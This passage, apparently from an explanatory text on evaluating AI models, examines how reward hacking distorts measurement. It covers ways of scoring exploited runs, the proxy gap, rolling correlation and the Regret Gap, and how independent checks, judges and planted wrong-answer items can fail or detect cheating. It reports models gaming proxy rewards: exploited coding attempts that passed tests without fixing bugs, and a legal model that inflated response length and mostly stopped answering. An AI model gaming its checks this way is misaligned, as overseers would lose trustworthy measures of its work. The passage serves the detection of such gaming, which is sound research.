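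| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and its tasks do not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

Counting exploited runs as successes measures how well the model satisfies the proxy scoring program. Counting them as failures measures how often it completes the tasks within the rules, but underestimates its ability if it could have done some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them means assuming that the model would have done about as well on those attempts as on the rest, and in this case it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only a retest with the exploits blocked would show how much of the difference between these scores is due to ability.

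### Summary metrics

Researchers often want a single number that warns them when a proxy has stopped working. The simplest is the *proxy gap*, which Wahi defines as a policy's average proxy reward minus its average true reward:

g = P − T.

The gap depends on the proxy's units. If a judge gives an average score of 8 out of 10 and the success rate is 0.6, the gap is 7.4. Rescaling the judge's scores to run from 0 to 1 reduces the gap to 0.2. Adding a point to every proxy score raises the gap by a point without changing how the proxy ranks outputs. Subtracting the starting policy's gap cancels a constant bonus like this, but the result still depends on the units.

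Even on a common scale, the gap between the two rewards does not show which one changed. The proxy-trained model in the worked example passes its tests 88 percent of the time and fixes 52 percent of the bugs, a gap of 36 points. A model that passed 98 percent and fixed 62 percent would have the same gap, as would one that passed 60 percent and fixed 24 percent. From a starting rate of 50 percent, fixing 62 percent of the bugs is an improvement, while fixing 24 percent is a drop of about half. Wahi therefore advises reporting both rewards alongside the gap.

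Sahoo and Shenk, who trained the legal model that stopped answering, tracked two other measures. One is the *rolling correlation* between the proxy and the true reward over the most recent outputs:

r(t) = corr(P, T) over the last W outputs.

The paper uses a window of 128, over which a healthy reward should give a value near 1. By the end of training the value was −0.020, which the paper interprets as a sign that the proxy's gains were unrelated to correctness.

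A correlation near zero does not show that task success fell. The true reward may have stayed flat while the proxy rose, or improved for reasons the proxy doesn't measure. If the model succeeds every time, the true reward does not vary and the correlation is undefined. Task success can also fall while the correlation stays high, because correlation ignores the average level. If every answer became worse by the same amount halfway through training, the correlation within later windows would be as high as before.

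The legal study defined true reward in a way that hid most of the drop in accuracy. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. At the start, the model answered 50 percent of the questions correctly and 40 percent wrongly, for an average of 0.10. After training, it answered 7.2 percent correctly and 3.7 percent wrongly, for an average of 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the true reward fell by less than 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the model also gave far fewer wrong answers.

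The other measure is the *Regret Gap*, which compares how much each reward has changed since the start:

RG(t) = [P(t) − P(0)] − α[T(t) − T(0)].

Here P(t) and T(t) are smoothed averages. The factor α converts true reward into units of proxy reward. It equals the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the true reward, both calculated over the first 10 percent of training. The final Regret Gap was 1.097, so the proxy had risen about 1.1 points more than the true reward could account for. Like the proxy gap, the Regret Gap can grow without any decline in true reward. If the true reward stays flat, the Regret Gap equals the increase in the proxy.

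The more serious problem is that α comes from a warm-up phase in which the two rewards are supposed to rise together. In the legal study, this phase covered roughly the first 48 of 476 training steps, but accuracy on held-out questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45, while the proxy rose from −0.350 to −0.088.

If the true reward falls during the warm-up, the Regret Gap can miss later damage completely. Suppose the proxy rises by 0.2 during the warm-up while the true reward falls by 0.1, so α is −2. If by the end of training the proxy has risen by 1 and the true reward has fallen by 0.5, the Regret Gap is 1 − (−2)(−0.5), or zero, because the formula treats the decline as the normal relationship between the two rewards. A plot of both rewards over time, next to the same plot for a clean control, would show the decline.

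### When the independent check fails

All of these measurements depend on the check that stands in for the true reward. An error that affects every model equally cancels out when we compare them, but a check that wrongly accepts exploits mainly inflates the score of the model that uses them. In the worked example, 360 of the 400 exploited attempts did not fix the bug. If the hidden tests wrongly accepted a tenth of those, the proxy-trained model's measured success would rise from 52 to 55.6 percent and the control's would not change, so the measured loss in success from exploitation would shrink from 13 points to 9.4. Reviewing a random sample of the exploited attempts that pass the check would reveal the error.

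A check can also measure the wrong property. Sahoo and Shenk tested whether the legal model's citations were plausible, and all 12 case names their program extracted after training passed. But to pass, a case name needed only at least three letters in each party's name. The most frequent one, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Only searching a case database could show which cases exist.

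Another of their diagnostics, a score for how lawyerly a response looked, depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. As training pushed responses to the length limit, nearly all received almost the maximum score, so the diagnostic could no longer distinguish between them. A gold reward model that also rewards long answers would be worse, because it would score the exploit as an improvement.

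Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each accept 10 percent of exploited answers, and an answer has to satisfy both. If their errors are independent, 1 percent of exploited answers get through. If both accept the same answers because they overrate the same confident phrasing, 10 percent still get through. Wahi warns that judges in a panel can share a preference for length or familiar wording, and that repeated optimisation against the panel can find it.

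Testing a model on new questions with the same judge can reveal that it memorised the old ones, but not that it learned which answers that judge scores highly. Changing the judge can reveal this learning, but may miss memorisation if the questions stay the same.

To detect leaked answers, Wahi recommends adding a few items whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A model that does the task properly should fail them, so a pass suggests it has seen the answer key. A pass could also result from coincidence or a bug in the evaluator, so it justifies investigation but doesn't prove cheating. These items have to stay out of the main score, which would otherwise reward wrong answers.
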